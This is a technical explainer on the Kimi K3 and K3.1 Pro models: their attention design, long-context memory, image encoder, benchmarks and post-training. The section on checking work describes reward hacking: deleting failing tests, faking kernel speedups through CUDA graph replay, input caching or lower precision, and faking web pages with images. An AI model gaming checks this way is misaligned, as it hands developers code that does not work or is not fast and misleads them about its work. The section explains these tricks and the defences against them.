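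The division can fail when the fading is strong. If the total fell to e⁻¹⁰⁰, dividing by it would mean multiplying by e¹⁰⁰, but the largest number in the 16-bit format BF16 is about e⁸⁸·⁷. Kimi Linear avoided this by calculating the pairs within a block separately, without the Tensor Cores. In K3, each g is above −5, so the total over 16 tokens stays above e⁻⁸⁰ and its reciprocal stays below e⁸⁰, which fits in BF16. With blocks of 18 tokens, the reciprocal could approach e⁹⁰, which doesn't fit.

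All of this work can now run on the Tensor Cores. Their speed advantage of roughly 15 to 1 is the most these calculations can gain. The model as a whole gains less because it does a great deal of other work. The change barely limits the memory, since a row can still fade to 0.0045% of its content after two tokens.

### Why 24 layers keep a record of every token

A fixed-size memory can return exact details only while their keys stay clearly distinct. In the two-row example, suppose a third variable has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (10, 0). With β = 1 and no fading, KDA stores it so that a query for it returns (10, 0). But storing it changes the rows to (7.28, 1.44) and (7.04, −1.08), so a query for "due" now returns (7.28, 1.44) instead of (2, 6). Two dimensions have room for only two keys at right angles, so any third key overlaps with at least one of them. A K3 head has room for 128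 keys at right angles to one another.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general argument. Such a layer can use earlier text only through its memory, so it can never return more information than the memory holds. K3 is far from that limit. Its KDA matrices contain 108.5 million numbers, or about 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. A token from K3's vocabulary of 160,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a million tokens carry no more than about 18 million bits. The more immediate difficulty is that the matrices hold overlapping sums, and the network has to select what to keep before it receives a later question.

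Full attention avoids this because it keeps a separate record of each token. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a small model with a memory of 64 numbers failed to retrieve the exact item 99.4% of the time. Adding one full-attention layer cut the error to zero. They acknowledge that the second model had more memory, so the result shows that a growing record helps, not that full attention uses the same space more efficiently.

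K3 therefore alternates the two types. Three KDA layers are followed by one Gated MLA layer, and this pattern occurs 23 times. One more Gated MLA layer at the end brings the total to 93. If the KDA memories no longer hold the billing program's function name exactly, a Gated MLA layer can still find the token itself.

MLA (multi-head latent attention) is a method from DeepSeek that makes these records smaller. Ordinary attention with 96 heads would store 96 keys and 96 values of 128 numbers each, or 24,576 numbers per token in every layer. MLA stores 576 numbers that all the heads share, and it reconstructs each head's key and value from them when needed. Gated MLA also multiplies each number in the layer's output by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. Softmax weights always add up to one, so a head returns something even when no earlier token is relevant, and the gate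 can reduce that output.

The Gated MLA layers depend on the KDA layers for word order. Attention scores depend on how keys match queries, not on the distance between tokens, so most models add a position signal, usually by rotating the vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. K3 has no such signal in any layer. In KDA, older content has been faded and erased more times than recent content, and Moonshot AI relies on this to convey order and distance to the rest of the network.

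### Keeping track of cycles

KDA also has difficulty with information that repeats in a cycle, such as the month in a billing program. A model could store the month as a direction on a circle, so that each "next month" turns the direction by 30 degrees and twelve turns bring it back to the start. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) proves that a standard KDA update cannot make such a turn. With α between 0 and 1, a single update can shrink the memory along certain directions but cannot rotate it.

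To fix this, they let α range from −1 to 1 and β from 0 to 2. A negative α flips one axis of the memory, and β = 2 turns the erase step into a second flip, across a line at any angle. Two flips in a row make a rotation. For example, with α = (−1, 1), β = 2 and the key (0.707, 0.707), repeated updates turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), then (−1, 0), then (0, −1), then back into (1, 0). A layer could use this four-step cycle to count the quarters of a year.

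The extended version, Complex KDA, performed better than the other variants on sequences longer than those in its training, in tests that included tracking the order of three or four objects through repeated shuffles. It ran at 96–97% of the speed of standard KDA. But when Siems and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of text, the two versions did about equally well, so the limitation seems to matter little for ordinary language at that size. The limitation also applies only to a single update in a single layer. K3 has 93 layers and can write out intermediate steps, so it may well count months correctly by other means.

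### The memory needed for a million tokens

A Gated MLA layer stores 576 numbers for each token, which take up 1,152 bytes if each number takes two bytes. The 24 layers need 27,648 bytes per token, or 27 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). For 1,048,576 tokens, the total is exactly 27 GiB.

The KDA layers use the same amount of memory however long the text is. Each layer stores 96 matrices of 128 × 128 numbers, which take up 3 MiB. It also needs 216 KiB for a preliminary step that mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the three tokens before it. The 69 layers together use about 222 MiB.

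| Design | Growth per token | Fixed part | Total at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3, with 69 KDA and 24 Gated MLA layers | 27 KiB | 222 MiB | 27.2 GiB |
| All 93 layers MLA | 104.6 KiB | None | 104.6 GiB |
| All 93 layers ordinary attention | 4,464 KiB | None | 4,464 GiB |

Compressing the records with MLA saves much more memory than KDA does. MLA divides the memory by about 43, and replacing 69 of the 93 MLA layers with KDA divides what is left by a further 3.8. That second factor cannot exceed 93/24, or about 3.9, because the memory for the 24 remaining MLA layers keeps growing with each token. Below about 2,900 tokens, the mixed design needs more memory than MLA alone, because the KDA layers take up a fixed amount from the first token.

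In practice, servers may store the KDA matrices at four bytes per number, which would match the LMSYS figure of about 54 MB on each of eight chips, or roughly 430 MB in total. That total is still less than 2% of the memory for a full window.

When eight chips split a layer's heads among themselves, each chip needs its own copy of the 27 GiB of MLA records, because every head uses them. One conversation that fills the window would then take up 216 GiB. LMSYS therefore divides the records by position, so that each chip holds the records for every eighth token. The chips search their own shares and combine the results. This lets the same hardware hold about 7.9 times as much text.

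The KDA layers save computation as well as memory. Moonshot's Kimi Linear paper reports that a model much smaller than K3, with the same three-to-one mix of layers, generated output up to six times as fast at a million tokens as it would with full attention in every layer. K3's 24 Gated MLA layers still compare each new token with all the earlier ones, and K3.1 Pro's sparse attention reduces this computation. It may save less memory than computation, since a sparse layer normally has to keep a record of every token it might select later.

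### Extending the window in stages

Moonshot AI trained K3 with a context window that grew in four stages, from 8,000 tokens to 64,000, then 256,000 and finally a million. IntuitionLabs' *Kimi K3 Long-Context Evaluation* (2026) places the first two stages in the main part of pre-training and the last two in the cooldown, a final phase in which training makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the model.

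The main reason for working in stages is to save compute. A full-attention layer compares each token with half the window on average. That is about 4,000 comparisons per token at the first stage and 524,000 at the last, or 128 times as many. A model can learn grammar, facts and most programming patterns from short texts, so using the longest window throughout would be wasteful.

Long texts also don't necessarily teach a model to use its whole window, because the last few pages are often enough to predict the next word. So for the long stages, Moonshot created artificial tasks that the model could solve only by combining information from across the million tokens.

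A text of that length has to be divided among several chips, and KDA makes this harder than plain linear attention would. In plain linear attention, each chip could build a matrix from its own part of the text, and the chips could simply add up the results. With KDA, the later parts also fade and erase what the earlier parts wrote. Each chip therefore calculates two matrices per head. One, M, describes what its part of the text does to any memory it receives, and the other, W, contains what its part adds. The memory after that part is then

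S(after) = M × S(before) + W

Both matrices have 128 × 128 entries no matter how long the part is, so the chips exchange little data. Tim Rots, who independently implemented K3's design from the technical report, tried simple addition instead, and the result was off by more than 10%. With the two-matrix method, four processes produced the same memory as one, apart from rounding errors.

### Reusing earlier work between turns

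An agent's accumulated history goes back into the model at every step, so each input begins with the same text as the one before. If the server has kept its calculations for this shared beginning, called a prefix, it only has to process the new text. Moonshot's technical report gives the example of a coding request with 400,000 tokens of history and 4,000 new ones. If the server has stored its calculations for the history, it processes only about 1% of the total.

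The MLA layers' records never change once written, so the server can simply keep those for the shared part and drop the rest. A KDA layer overwrites its memory at every token and can't be run backwards to an earlier point. The server therefore needs a copy of the memory from exactly where the new text begins, or it has to recalculate from an earlier copy (vLLM, 2026).

Saving copies very often would take too much space. At two bytes per number, one copy for all 69 KDA layers is as large as the MLA records for about 8,400 tokens. Saving a copy every 512 tokens would take about 169 GiB for the 400,000-token history, whose MLA records take up only about 10 GiB.

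K3's system therefore saves copies at only some of these points. It divides the text into blocks of 512 tokens and gives each block a fingerprint computed from all the text up to the end of that block. For a new request, it finds the longest run of blocks that matches a stored history and continues from the last saved KDA copy within that run. For example, if the match ends at token 2,560 and a copy was saved there, the server doesn't need to recalculate anything before that point.

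The older method in vLLM could find matches only at the boundaries of the large memory blocks that hold the KDA copies, each covering several thousand tokens. Two requests could share nearly all their text and still fail to reuse the stored work because the shared text did not end at a block boundary. The newer method can find matches inside a block.

Several requests may continue from the same stored history, for example when an agent tries two different fixes for the date bug. The server gives each request its own copy of the KDA memory so that one request doesn't overwrite what another needs. LMSYS also saves a copy at the point where the histories diverge, because later attempts are likely to start there.

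### How well K3 uses the full window

A model with a million-token window accepts a text of that length but may not find everything in it. The most direct evidence on K3 comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. An agent may have to open many pages to find an answer, and each page adds to its history. In Moonshot AI's tests, K3 scored 91.2% when the system condensed the older part of the history each time the total passed 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% when it kept the whole history, up to a million tokens.

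IntuitionLabs takes the result as a sign that condensing the history can work as well as keeping all of it, or slightly better. The first claim is reasonable, but the 0.8-point difference is too small to support the second, since it amounts to about ten questions and is within the range of chance. The full-window score shows that K3 can work through long searches without its performance collapsing as old web pages pile up.

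The result is much weaker evidence about finding one particular detail in a million tokens. The two runs differ only on questions where the history passes 300,000 tokens, and the published scores do not include the number of such questions. An agent that loses track of a fact can also search for it again. The result also does not show how much KDA contributed and how much the 24 Gated MLA layers did, because Moonshot did not run a version of K3 with full attention throughout.

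K3 also did well on AA-LCR, a test from Artificial Analysis that requires reasoning over several long documents. It scored 74.7, while two of the models Moonshot chose for comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, scored 74.3 and 70.0. The test's original version used document sets of about 100,000 tokens each, a tenth of K3's window.

Researchers usually test exact recall by hiding a single fact at different depths in a long text and asking the model for it. As of September 2026, IntuitionLabs had found no published K3 results from this kind of test, or from RULER or LongBench, two broader sets of long-text tasks. Results can vary a lot with the difficulty of the task. In an OpenAI test using texts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 Thinking had to retrieve one of several nearly identical passages. It was almost always right with four passages but scored 77% with eight.

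Independent tests of this kind do not seem to exist for K3.1 Pro either. K3's results are only a partial guide because Moonshot replaced the layers that K3 relies on for exact recall with sparse layers, which can use a detail only if they first select the right tokens. If the selection works well, K3.1 Pro may recall details as well as K3 does, and its additional training may even have made it better at using long histories. A recall test of both models at several lengths up to a million tokens would measure the combined effect of the sparse layers and the additional training.

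## How the model handles images

The model turns images into tokens that share the context window with text, and the same 93 layers process both. K3 and K3.1 Pro make pictures and 3D scenes by writing code that draws them.

### From pixels to tokens

A separate network, the vision encoder, turns pixels into vectors that the language layers can use. K3's encoder, MoonViT-V2, has 401 million parameters, about 0.014% of the model's total. K3.1 Pro presumably inherits it. Two users of Hugging Face have extracted the encoder from K3's download and documented its dimensions. AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2* covers the encoder itself, and immanuelpeter, in *MoonViT-V2*, adds the layers that connect it to the language network. A screenshot of 1,400 by 840 pixels goes through four steps:

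1. The software cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 100 × 60 = 6,000 patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 588 numbers.
2. The encoder converts each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers and passes all the vectors through 27 layers. Attention lets each patch draw on the others, so a lone vertical stroke can be read as a "1" or an "l" depending on what surrounds it.
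3. A step called pixel shuffle joins the vectors of each 2 × 2 square of patches end to end. The 6,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers become 1,500 vectors of 4,096. The step has no learned parameters and discards nothing.
4. Two matrices, with an activation function between them, convert each vector from 4,096 numbers to 7,168, the width of a text token's vector.

The model then puts the 1,500 results in the sequence, between any text before and after the image, and processes them like any other tokens.

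Merging the patches greatly reduces computation, because the language network is so much larger than the encoder. The rule of thumb of two operations per active parameter gives about 5 trillion operations for the encoder on this screenshot and about 312 trillion for the language network. Without merging, the language network would need about 1,248 trillion. The drawback is that each token has to represent a square of 28 × 28 pixels, which holds about three letters on an ordinary screen.

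Baseten, which hosts models, charges for K3's images by the number of these squares. At its rate of $3 per million input tokens, the screenshot costs just under half a cent. The largest image the encoder takes is about 3,584 pixels on each side, or 16,384 tokens, and 64 images of that size would fill the context window. Moonshot advises against images above 4,096 × 2,160 pixels, since they take longer to process without improving the model's understanding.

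### Why Moonshot trained the encoder from scratch

Developers usually start from an encoder already trained to match images with captions. This contrastive training adjusts the encoder so that each image's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. Google's SigLIP is a widely used encoder of this kind. MoonViT, the earlier Moonshot encoder introduced in *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025), also started from SigLIP, according to AI4Industry.

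The image encoder, MoonViT-V2, started with random weights and was trained jointly with the language network on next-token prediction. Suppose the training data contains a scanned invoice followed by a transcript. The model can predict "28 February" reliably only if the encoder passes on those characters, so when the prediction is wrong, training adjusts the encoder as well as the language layers. Contrastive training does less to make an encoder capture such details, because the encoder can match the invoice to the caption "an invoice on white paper" without them.

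The training data included captions, scanned text, web pages, video, games, 3D objects and engineering drawings, as well as examples in which the model must give an object's coordinates in the picture. With an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, Moonshot had already moved towards training on text and images together. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues for this over the conventional approach, which it describes as adding images mainly in the later stages of training, in high proportions.

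Moonshot AI dropped SigLIP to make training more stable. After each batch of data, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the adjustment to every parameter. If the gradient suddenly becomes very large, one batch can change the encoder abruptly, and the language network then receives vectors unlike those it has adapted to. When Moonshot AI compared the two starting points, the encoder based on SigLIP had larger gradients throughout joint training, with frequent spikes. MoonViT-V2 had steady gradients and matched the older encoder on vision tests.

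MoonViT-V2 trained more smoothly than the encoder it was compared with, but their scores were similar. The two encoders also seem to differ in more than their starting weights. MoonViT-V2 uses a simpler normalisation step and omits biases, the constants that networks often add after a matrix multiplication. AI4Industry also lists these changes under training stability, so they may account for some of the improvement. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that contrastive training is unnecessary.

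The result also may not apply to small models. *UltraViT* (2026), a paper on encoders for phones and similar devices, argues that when the language model is small, next-token prediction forces the encoder to take over some of the language modelling, which wastes capacity it needs for vision. K3's language network is large enough to do the language modelling itself. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an encoder that DeepSeek also trained from scratch. It merges nine patches into each token instead of four.

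### Text, images and, in some places, video

Moonshot's model card for K3 is inconsistent about whether the model accepts video. It describes an understanding of "text, images, and video within the same model", but the specifications on the same page list the modality as "Text, Image". Moonshot AI's *use kimi vision model*, a guide for API developers, is clearer. It lists both K3 and K3.1 Pro among the models that understand images and video, and gives nine accepted video formats, including MP4.

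According to the API guide, the number of tokens an image uses rises with its resolution, as the encoder's design would require. The guide covers K3.1 Pro, so it must date from October 2026 or later. An undated Moonshot AI help page, *Model Selection and Performance Comparison*, states that every image uses a fixed 1,024 tokens and that video files are unsupported, but it probably describes an earlier version of the service.

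The encoder itself can process video. It takes up to four frames at a time, applies attention within and between frames, and then pools the four into one set of tokens. Four frames of 1,400 × 840 pixels would therefore take 1,500 tokens instead of 6,000. Moonshot also published K3's scores on two video tests.

Video support is less consistent outside Moonshot's service. NVIDIA (2026) lists only text and images as inputs for K3. Baseten warns customers not to send video to K3.1 Pro because the requests fail with a server error. One likely reason is that the software released with the weights lacks the code that picks frames from a video and prepares them for the encoder. An outside contributor proposed adding this code on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for K3, and later wrote that the Kimi team had not replied. The proposal leaves out the soundtrack, and Moonshot's guide does not list audio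 as an input either.

K3 and K3.1 Pro accept text, images and video through Moonshot's API. A company that runs the downloaded weights can rely on support for text and images but may have to add video support itself. In both cases, developers have to enter SVG files, which describe a drawing in code, as text. Moonshot's API rejects the files themselves, and Moonshot asks developers to paste in the code.

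### Revising code from a screenshot

Suppose the billing program now calculates every due date correctly, but "30 September" is so long that it overlaps the total on the printed invoice. The tests pass because they only compare dates. The model needs to see the page to notice the fault, so the harness opens the invoice in a browser, takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input. The model detects the overlap from the image tokens, changes the column width and requests another screenshot.

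Moonshot AI calls this "vision in the loop" and promotes it for games, web pages and computer-aided design (CAD). At 1,500 tokens per screenshot, a hundred rounds use about a seventh of the context window, not counting code and reasoning. A screenshot shows only one view at one moment, so the model can miss a fault that appears when a door opens or the camera turns, unless it checks those cases.

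Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro works with the game engines Unity, Unreal Engine and Godot, and that its 3D scenes have better composition and animation than before. *实测Kimi K3.1* (2026), a test by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, gives some independent support. The outlet asked both K3 and K3.1 Pro for a 3D scene of a giant ring-shaped sea gate, a terraced city and a tide that rises and falls, all in a single web file that works offline. The ships, the waterlines and the flooding of the city square had to change with the tide, so moving a flat blue surface up and down was not enough.

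Both models produced a working file that used no outside images or code libraries. In K3's opening view, hillsides filled much of the frame and the city was hard to make out at the back of the bay. K3.1 Pro spread the buildings along both shores, gave the square clear rings of steps, and made the copper and stone easy to tell apart. K3 imitated reflections on the water with a calculated sky, highlights from the sun and streaks of light. K3.1 Pro added a second, mirrored camera that draws the city and ships again and projects the result onto the water, so each reflection matches an actual object.

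K3.1 Pro was less careful about its settings for the highest tide. A model can easily leave in such a fault if it judges its work mainly from the opening view. However, 硅星人 compared only the finished scenes, not the steps that led to them, so the test cannot show whether this happened here, or whether K3.1 Pro composed a better scene from the start or corrected a worse one after looking at it.

### Vision scores, with and without tools

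Moonshot AI published a full set of vision results for K3 in July. Where the table has two scores, K3 could use Python for the second, which let it crop an image, enlarge part of it or measure distances. All scores are percentages, and Moonshot AI ran K3 at its highest reasoning effort.

| Test | Task | K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions about images | 81.6 / 83.4 | 81.2 / 86.5 | 83.0 / 84.6 |
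| CharXiv | Reasoning about charts in research papers | 84.8 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 93.5 | 84.6 / 89.1 |
| MathVision | Maths problems with diagrams | 94.3 / 97.8 | 94.8 / 98.6 | 95.8 / 97.8 |
| ZeroBench | Very hard visual puzzles, five attempts each | 23.0 / 41.0 | 23.0 / 46.0 | 17.0 / 35.0 |
| OmniDocBench | Converting document pages to text | 91.1 | 89.8 | 85.8 |
| PerceptionBench | Basic perception, Moonshot's own test | 58.5 | 57.2 | 59.7 |
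| WorldVQA | Recognising what a picture shows | 51.0 | 56.7 | 41.8 |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos with subtitles | 90.0 | Not given | 89.5 |

K3 was roughly level with the best closed models of the time, ahead on documents and behind Claude Fable 5 on charts. All three models solved more than 94% of the illustrated maths problems in MathVision without tools, yet each got around 40% of the basic perception questions in PerceptionBench wrong, so the MathVision scores alone would overstate how well the models handle images.

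K3 scored 18 points higher on ZeroBench with Python than without it, 6.5 points higher on CharXiv and 1.8 points higher on MMMU-Pro. Both runs used the same weights, so the gains came from tool use rather than better vision.

This matters for the main vision-related result published for K3.1 Pro, on BenchCAD with tools. The model receives images of a mechanical part and writes CAD code to reconstruct it, and it can check its work visually as it goes. K3.1 Pro scored 92.7%, compared with 96.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra, so it fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much as Opus 5.5. Scores on this test have risen quickly. On 1 September 2026, the highest score in AnotherWrapper's *BenchCAD (With Tools)* (2026) was 84.3%, though the ranking then had results for only two models.

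K3's published results do not include BenchCAD, so K3.1 Pro's score of 92.7% doesn't show how much it improved over K3. Even a large improvement could come from seeing the part's proportions more accurately, writing better CAD code, or checking its work more often and stopping later. Moonshot's additional reinforcement learning could plausibly have improved all three.

No published comparison of K3 and K3.1 Pro separates better vision from better use of tools. Running both models on the tests in the table, with and without Python, would largely separate the two. Anyone with both downloads could also compare the weights of the two image encoders. If the weights were identical, any improvement in vision would have to come from the language layers making better use of the same image tokens.

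## How Kimi K3 was trained after pre-training

After pre-training, Moonshot trained K3 in three steps. It fine-tuned the model on examples, used reinforcement learning (RL) to turn copies of it into nine specialised models, and then trained one model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine. That final model is the K3 that people can download. Moonshot has documented these steps only for K3, and any of them may differ for K3.1 Pro.

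### Learning from worked examples

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the next token, as in pre-training, but the data consists of requests paired with good responses. An example based on the billing bug might contain the complaint, some reasoning, a request to open the date file, the file's contents and the corrected line. Training normally counts only the tokens the model would write itself, so the model learns to request the file rather than invent its contents.

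K3's examples follow a template in a markup language called XTML, according to Moonshot AI. Such a template labels the parts of a conversation, and the harness needs these labels to tell a request to run a program from a sentence that only mentions running one.

Before RL starts, fine-tuning has to make the model good enough to succeed at least occasionally. A model that writes its tool requests in the wrong format fails every rollout and learns nothing from them.

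### Nine specialised models

Moonshot AI produced nine models by running RL in three domains, which it calls general, agentic and coding, at three levels of reasoning effort in each. Each model is a complete network of 2.8 trillion parameters, unlike the 896 experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, which are small parts of one network.

Training on different domains separately may keep progress in one from undoing habits that another needs. For example, a coding agent earns rewards by running tests and trying again, while a model answering a simple question about a lease should usually just answer. Moonshot postponed this conflict until the last step, but had to produce nine models instead of one.

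*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes K3's rewards in some detail but mentions only one feature of the mathematical objective, regularisation applied to every token. Regularisation keeps the updated model close to the version that produced the rollouts. This is especially important for K3 because Moonshot pauses very long rollouts and finishes them after the next update, so the beginning of a rollout may come from an older version of the model than the end.

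A standard objective with such a term, though not necessarily K3's own, is

J = average reward − τ × D(new, old)

Training tries to make J as large as possible. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the old ones, and τ sets how much that movement reduces J. Suppose the old model runs the tests with probability 0.2, which always leads to a reward of 1, and otherwise declares the job finished, which always leads to a reward of 0. J is then largest when the new model runs the tests with probability 0.40 if τ = 1, or above 0.999 if τ = 0.1. A high τ therefore makes progress slower but safer when the rollouts are slightly out of date.

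### Reasoning effort and the token budget

A model that reasons at length on every request is expensive to run. Moonshot launched K3 with only its maximum reasoning setting and added the cheaper ones later. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the launch strained the company's computing capacity so much that it had to temporarily stop taking new subscriptions.

To train different levels of effort, Moonshot set a token budget for each problem and gave a reward of −1 to any rollout that exceeded it. In the earlier example, three of eight rollouts fixed the billing bug. If one of those three exceeded the budget, it would earn −1, the other two would earn 1 each, and the five that failed would earn 0, so the average reward would be 1/8.

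| Outcome | Rollouts | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes within the budget | 2 | 1 | +0.875 |
| Fails within the budget | 5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Exceeds the budget | 1 | −1 | −1.125 |

With these numbers, training discourages the overlong rollout nine times as strongly as a wrong answer, even though the fix in that rollout would have worked. The model learns to finish in time, but it may also learn to submit an answer it has not fully checked, because the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller than the penalty for running too long.

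Moonshot began with the largest budget and then reduced it gradually to get the lower-effort models. A tight budget from the start would probably have failed, because if all eight rollouts exceeded it, they would all receive −1 and the model would learn nothing about how to be brief. When the budget is reduced gradually, a few rollouts are usually short enough to learn from.

Users choose the level with a setting in each request. K3 offers "low", "high" and "max", with "max" as the default, and it always does some reasoning before it answers. K3.1 Pro also has three levels, which Willison lists as low, medium and max. The change from "high" to "medium" could be just a new name, or it could reflect a smaller budget in training. In both models, the setting triggers behavior learned in training and does not guarantee a maximum length. A developer who needs a firm limit has to set one separately.

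### Checking the work and catching cheats

RL rewards whatever passes the check, whether or not it is what the developer wanted. A model could pass the check for the billing bug by deleting the two tests that fail. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot designed its checks assuming that the model will try to cheat. It also scores a disposable copy of the finished sandbox, so that running the check cannot alter the original.

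One group of tasks asks the model to write GPU kernels, small programs that perform a single operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. The check compares the kernel's results and its speed with an expert's version. Since speed earns reward, the model has a reason to make the kernel look faster than it is, and Moonshot penalises three ways of doing so:

- **Replaying a recording.** A feature called CUDA graphs records a series of GPU operations and launches them all together. This is a legitimate way to reduce the delay before each operation, but it can improve the measured time without any improvement to the kernel.
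- **Caching inputs.** The program saves its result and returns it when the same input comes back. If a real calculation takes 10 milliseconds and a lookup takes 0.01, a test that repeats one input 100 times measures an average of 0.11 milliseconds. The kernel seems about 91 times as fast, but a user with new data gains nothing.
- **Reducing precision.** The kernel calculates with fewer bits than the task requires, which is faster but less accurate.

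The line between reducing precision and legitimate optimisation is not sharp. Moonshot tested several companies' models on a set of four kernel tasks, giving each model up to 24 hours for the set. Most of the models took small precision shortcuts, and Moonshot accepted the ones that stayed within its numerical tolerance. The penalty in training must use a similar threshold, and a model can learn to stay just within it.

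Moonshot has a direct interest in stopping the model from faking speed gains. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation, so faked gains would have slowed the company's own software.

Web-development tasks have a simpler rule. A project earns zero if it fails to build or if the model fakes the result, for example by putting a picture of a calculator on an invoice page instead of a working one. This stops the model from earning partial credit for an attractive page that doesn't work.

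Giving detected fakes a reward of zero is a weak deterrent, though, if honest failures also earn zero. If a successful project earns 1 and the check misses one fake in ten, a model that cannot solve the task earns 0.1 on average by faking and 0 by failing honestly. Training therefore still favours faking, and the size of the incentive depends on how often the check misses. If detected fakes earned −1 instead, faking would earn −0.8 on average.

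### Practice in different harnesses

A model trained in only one harness can learn the specifics of that harness along with the task. For example, it might learn to use an editing tool that replaces numbered lines, and then make mistakes with one that requires both the old text and the new text.

Moonshot therefore built a harness from interchangeable modules. These cover the tools, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the model's input), the method for shortening a long history, stored skills, stored memories, and subagents (helper agents that the model can give parts of a job to). The modules can reproduce Kimi Code, Claude Code and Codex, as well as two other agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes. Different groups of tasks use different combinations. Even three versions of each of these six parts would give 729 possible harnesses, so whatever helps the model in all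 of them is more likely to be skill at the task.

K3's scores vary little between harnesses. On Moonshot's own Kimi Code Bench 2.0, K3 scored 72.9% in Kimi Code and 73.7% in Claude Code, a difference of less than one of the benchmark's 80 tasks. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, K3 scored 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in a much simpler harness called mini-SWE-agent. Training in varied harnesses should produce this consistency, but showing that it was the cause would require comparing K3 with a version trained in a single harness.

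### Merging the nine models

The final step trains one model, the student, with the nine specialised models as its teachers. Moonshot calls the method Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation.

In older forms of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student learns to imitate it. The student then practises only in situations that the teacher gets into. Left to itself, it may open the wrong file, which a better model would rarely do, and it has never practised recovering from there. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it has written itself. For each rollout, the method works as follows:

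1. The student attempts a task at a given effort level, such as the billing bug at low effort.
2. The teacher for that domain and level, here the low-effort coding model, reads the student's rollout. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens at that point.
3. Each token earns a reward based on the teacher's probability and the student's own.
4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely.

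Moonshot AI limits the reward to a maximum size, R_max. If the limit applies equally in both directions, the reward for a token y is

R(y) = clip( ln[ P_teacher(y) / P_student(y) ], −R_max, R_max )

Both probabilities depend on all the text before y. Suppose the student has just edited the date file and its next token is "run", the start of a command to run the tests. The teacher gives this token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2. The ratio is 3, so the reward before clipping is ln 3, or about 1.10. Training will make the student more likely to run the tests in this situation.

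The table adds two other tokens the student might have written at the same point. The limit of 2 is only an illustration.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Reward before clipping | Reward if R_max is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "run" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| "done" | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| "delete" | 0.001 | 0.1 | −4.61 | −2 |

Without clipping, a rare token such as "delete" could outweigh many ordinary ones in the same update. If all the remaining tokens are treated as one token, the student's expected reward at this point is −0.66 per token before clipping. This average reaches its maximum, zero, only when the student's probabilities are the same as the teacher's.

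Moonshot also applies an operation called stop-gradient to the student's probability in the formula. Training changes that probability, but stop-gradient makes the software treat it as a fixed number when calculating the reward's effect. The reward can then be used like a reward from a test, and distillation can run on the same system as the earlier RL.

The main advantage of training with a teacher is the amount of feedback. For a rollout of 20,000 tokens, the tests give a single pass or fail, while the teacher scores every token and gives a low score at the exact point where the student went wrong. But the scores measure how closely the student agrees with the teacher, not whether its work is correct. If the coding teacher habitually rewrites more code than it should, the student is rewarded for doing the same.

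Real tasks also span domains. An agent might look up a new tax rule on the web and then change a billing program to follow it, which requires skills from both the agentic and the coding teachers. Moonshot AI says that K3's training led to "compositional generalization", meaning the model can combine skills it learned separately. This ability matters more for the merged model than for its teachers, because users don't say which teacher a request belongs to.

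Other developers also combined specialised training with on-policy distillation in 2026. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a paper on how well the method generalises, cites both K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose title refers to "cascade RL and multi-domain on-policy distillation". Cascade RL trains a model on one domain after another, whereas Moonshot trained a separate teacher model for each combination of domain and effort setting. Some coding agents were trained in an order closer to K3's, with specialised training, large-scale RL on agent tasks and then distillation into one model.

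### Training with four-bit weights

Large models are cheaper to run if each weight takes up fewer bits. Moonshot AI trained K3 with rounded weights from supervised fine-tuning onward. This method, called quantisation-aware training, lets the network adapt to the rounding errors, which it can't do if the weights are rounded only after training.

The weights use a format called MXFP4. Each weight is stored in four bits, which can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. To represent larger or smaller weights, each group of 32 shares a scale, a power of two that multiplies these values. Suppose a group's largest weight is 0.5 and its scale is 1/8. The weight 0.5 is 4 times the scale, so it stays exact. A weight of 0.11 is 0.88 times the scale, which rounds to 1, so the weight becomes 0.125. Likewise, −0.27 becomes −0.25, and 0.02 becomes zero.

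Training adjustments are often far smaller than these gaps. If training added 0.001 to the rounded weight of 0.125, the result would round back to 0.125. The usual solution is to keep a more precise copy of each weight. The network calculates with the rounded version, but training adjusts the precise one. After 47 adjustments of 0.001, the original 0.11 has grown to 0.157, and its rounded version moves up to the next value, 0.1875.

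The shared scale takes eight bits, which adds a quarter of a bit to each weight. At 4.25 bits each, the 2.72 trillion parameters in K3's routed experts take about 1.45 terabytes. The rest of the network takes about 0.11 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The total matches the 1.56-terabyte download, which suggests that Moonshot rounded the routed experts to four bits and left nearly everything else at higher precision.

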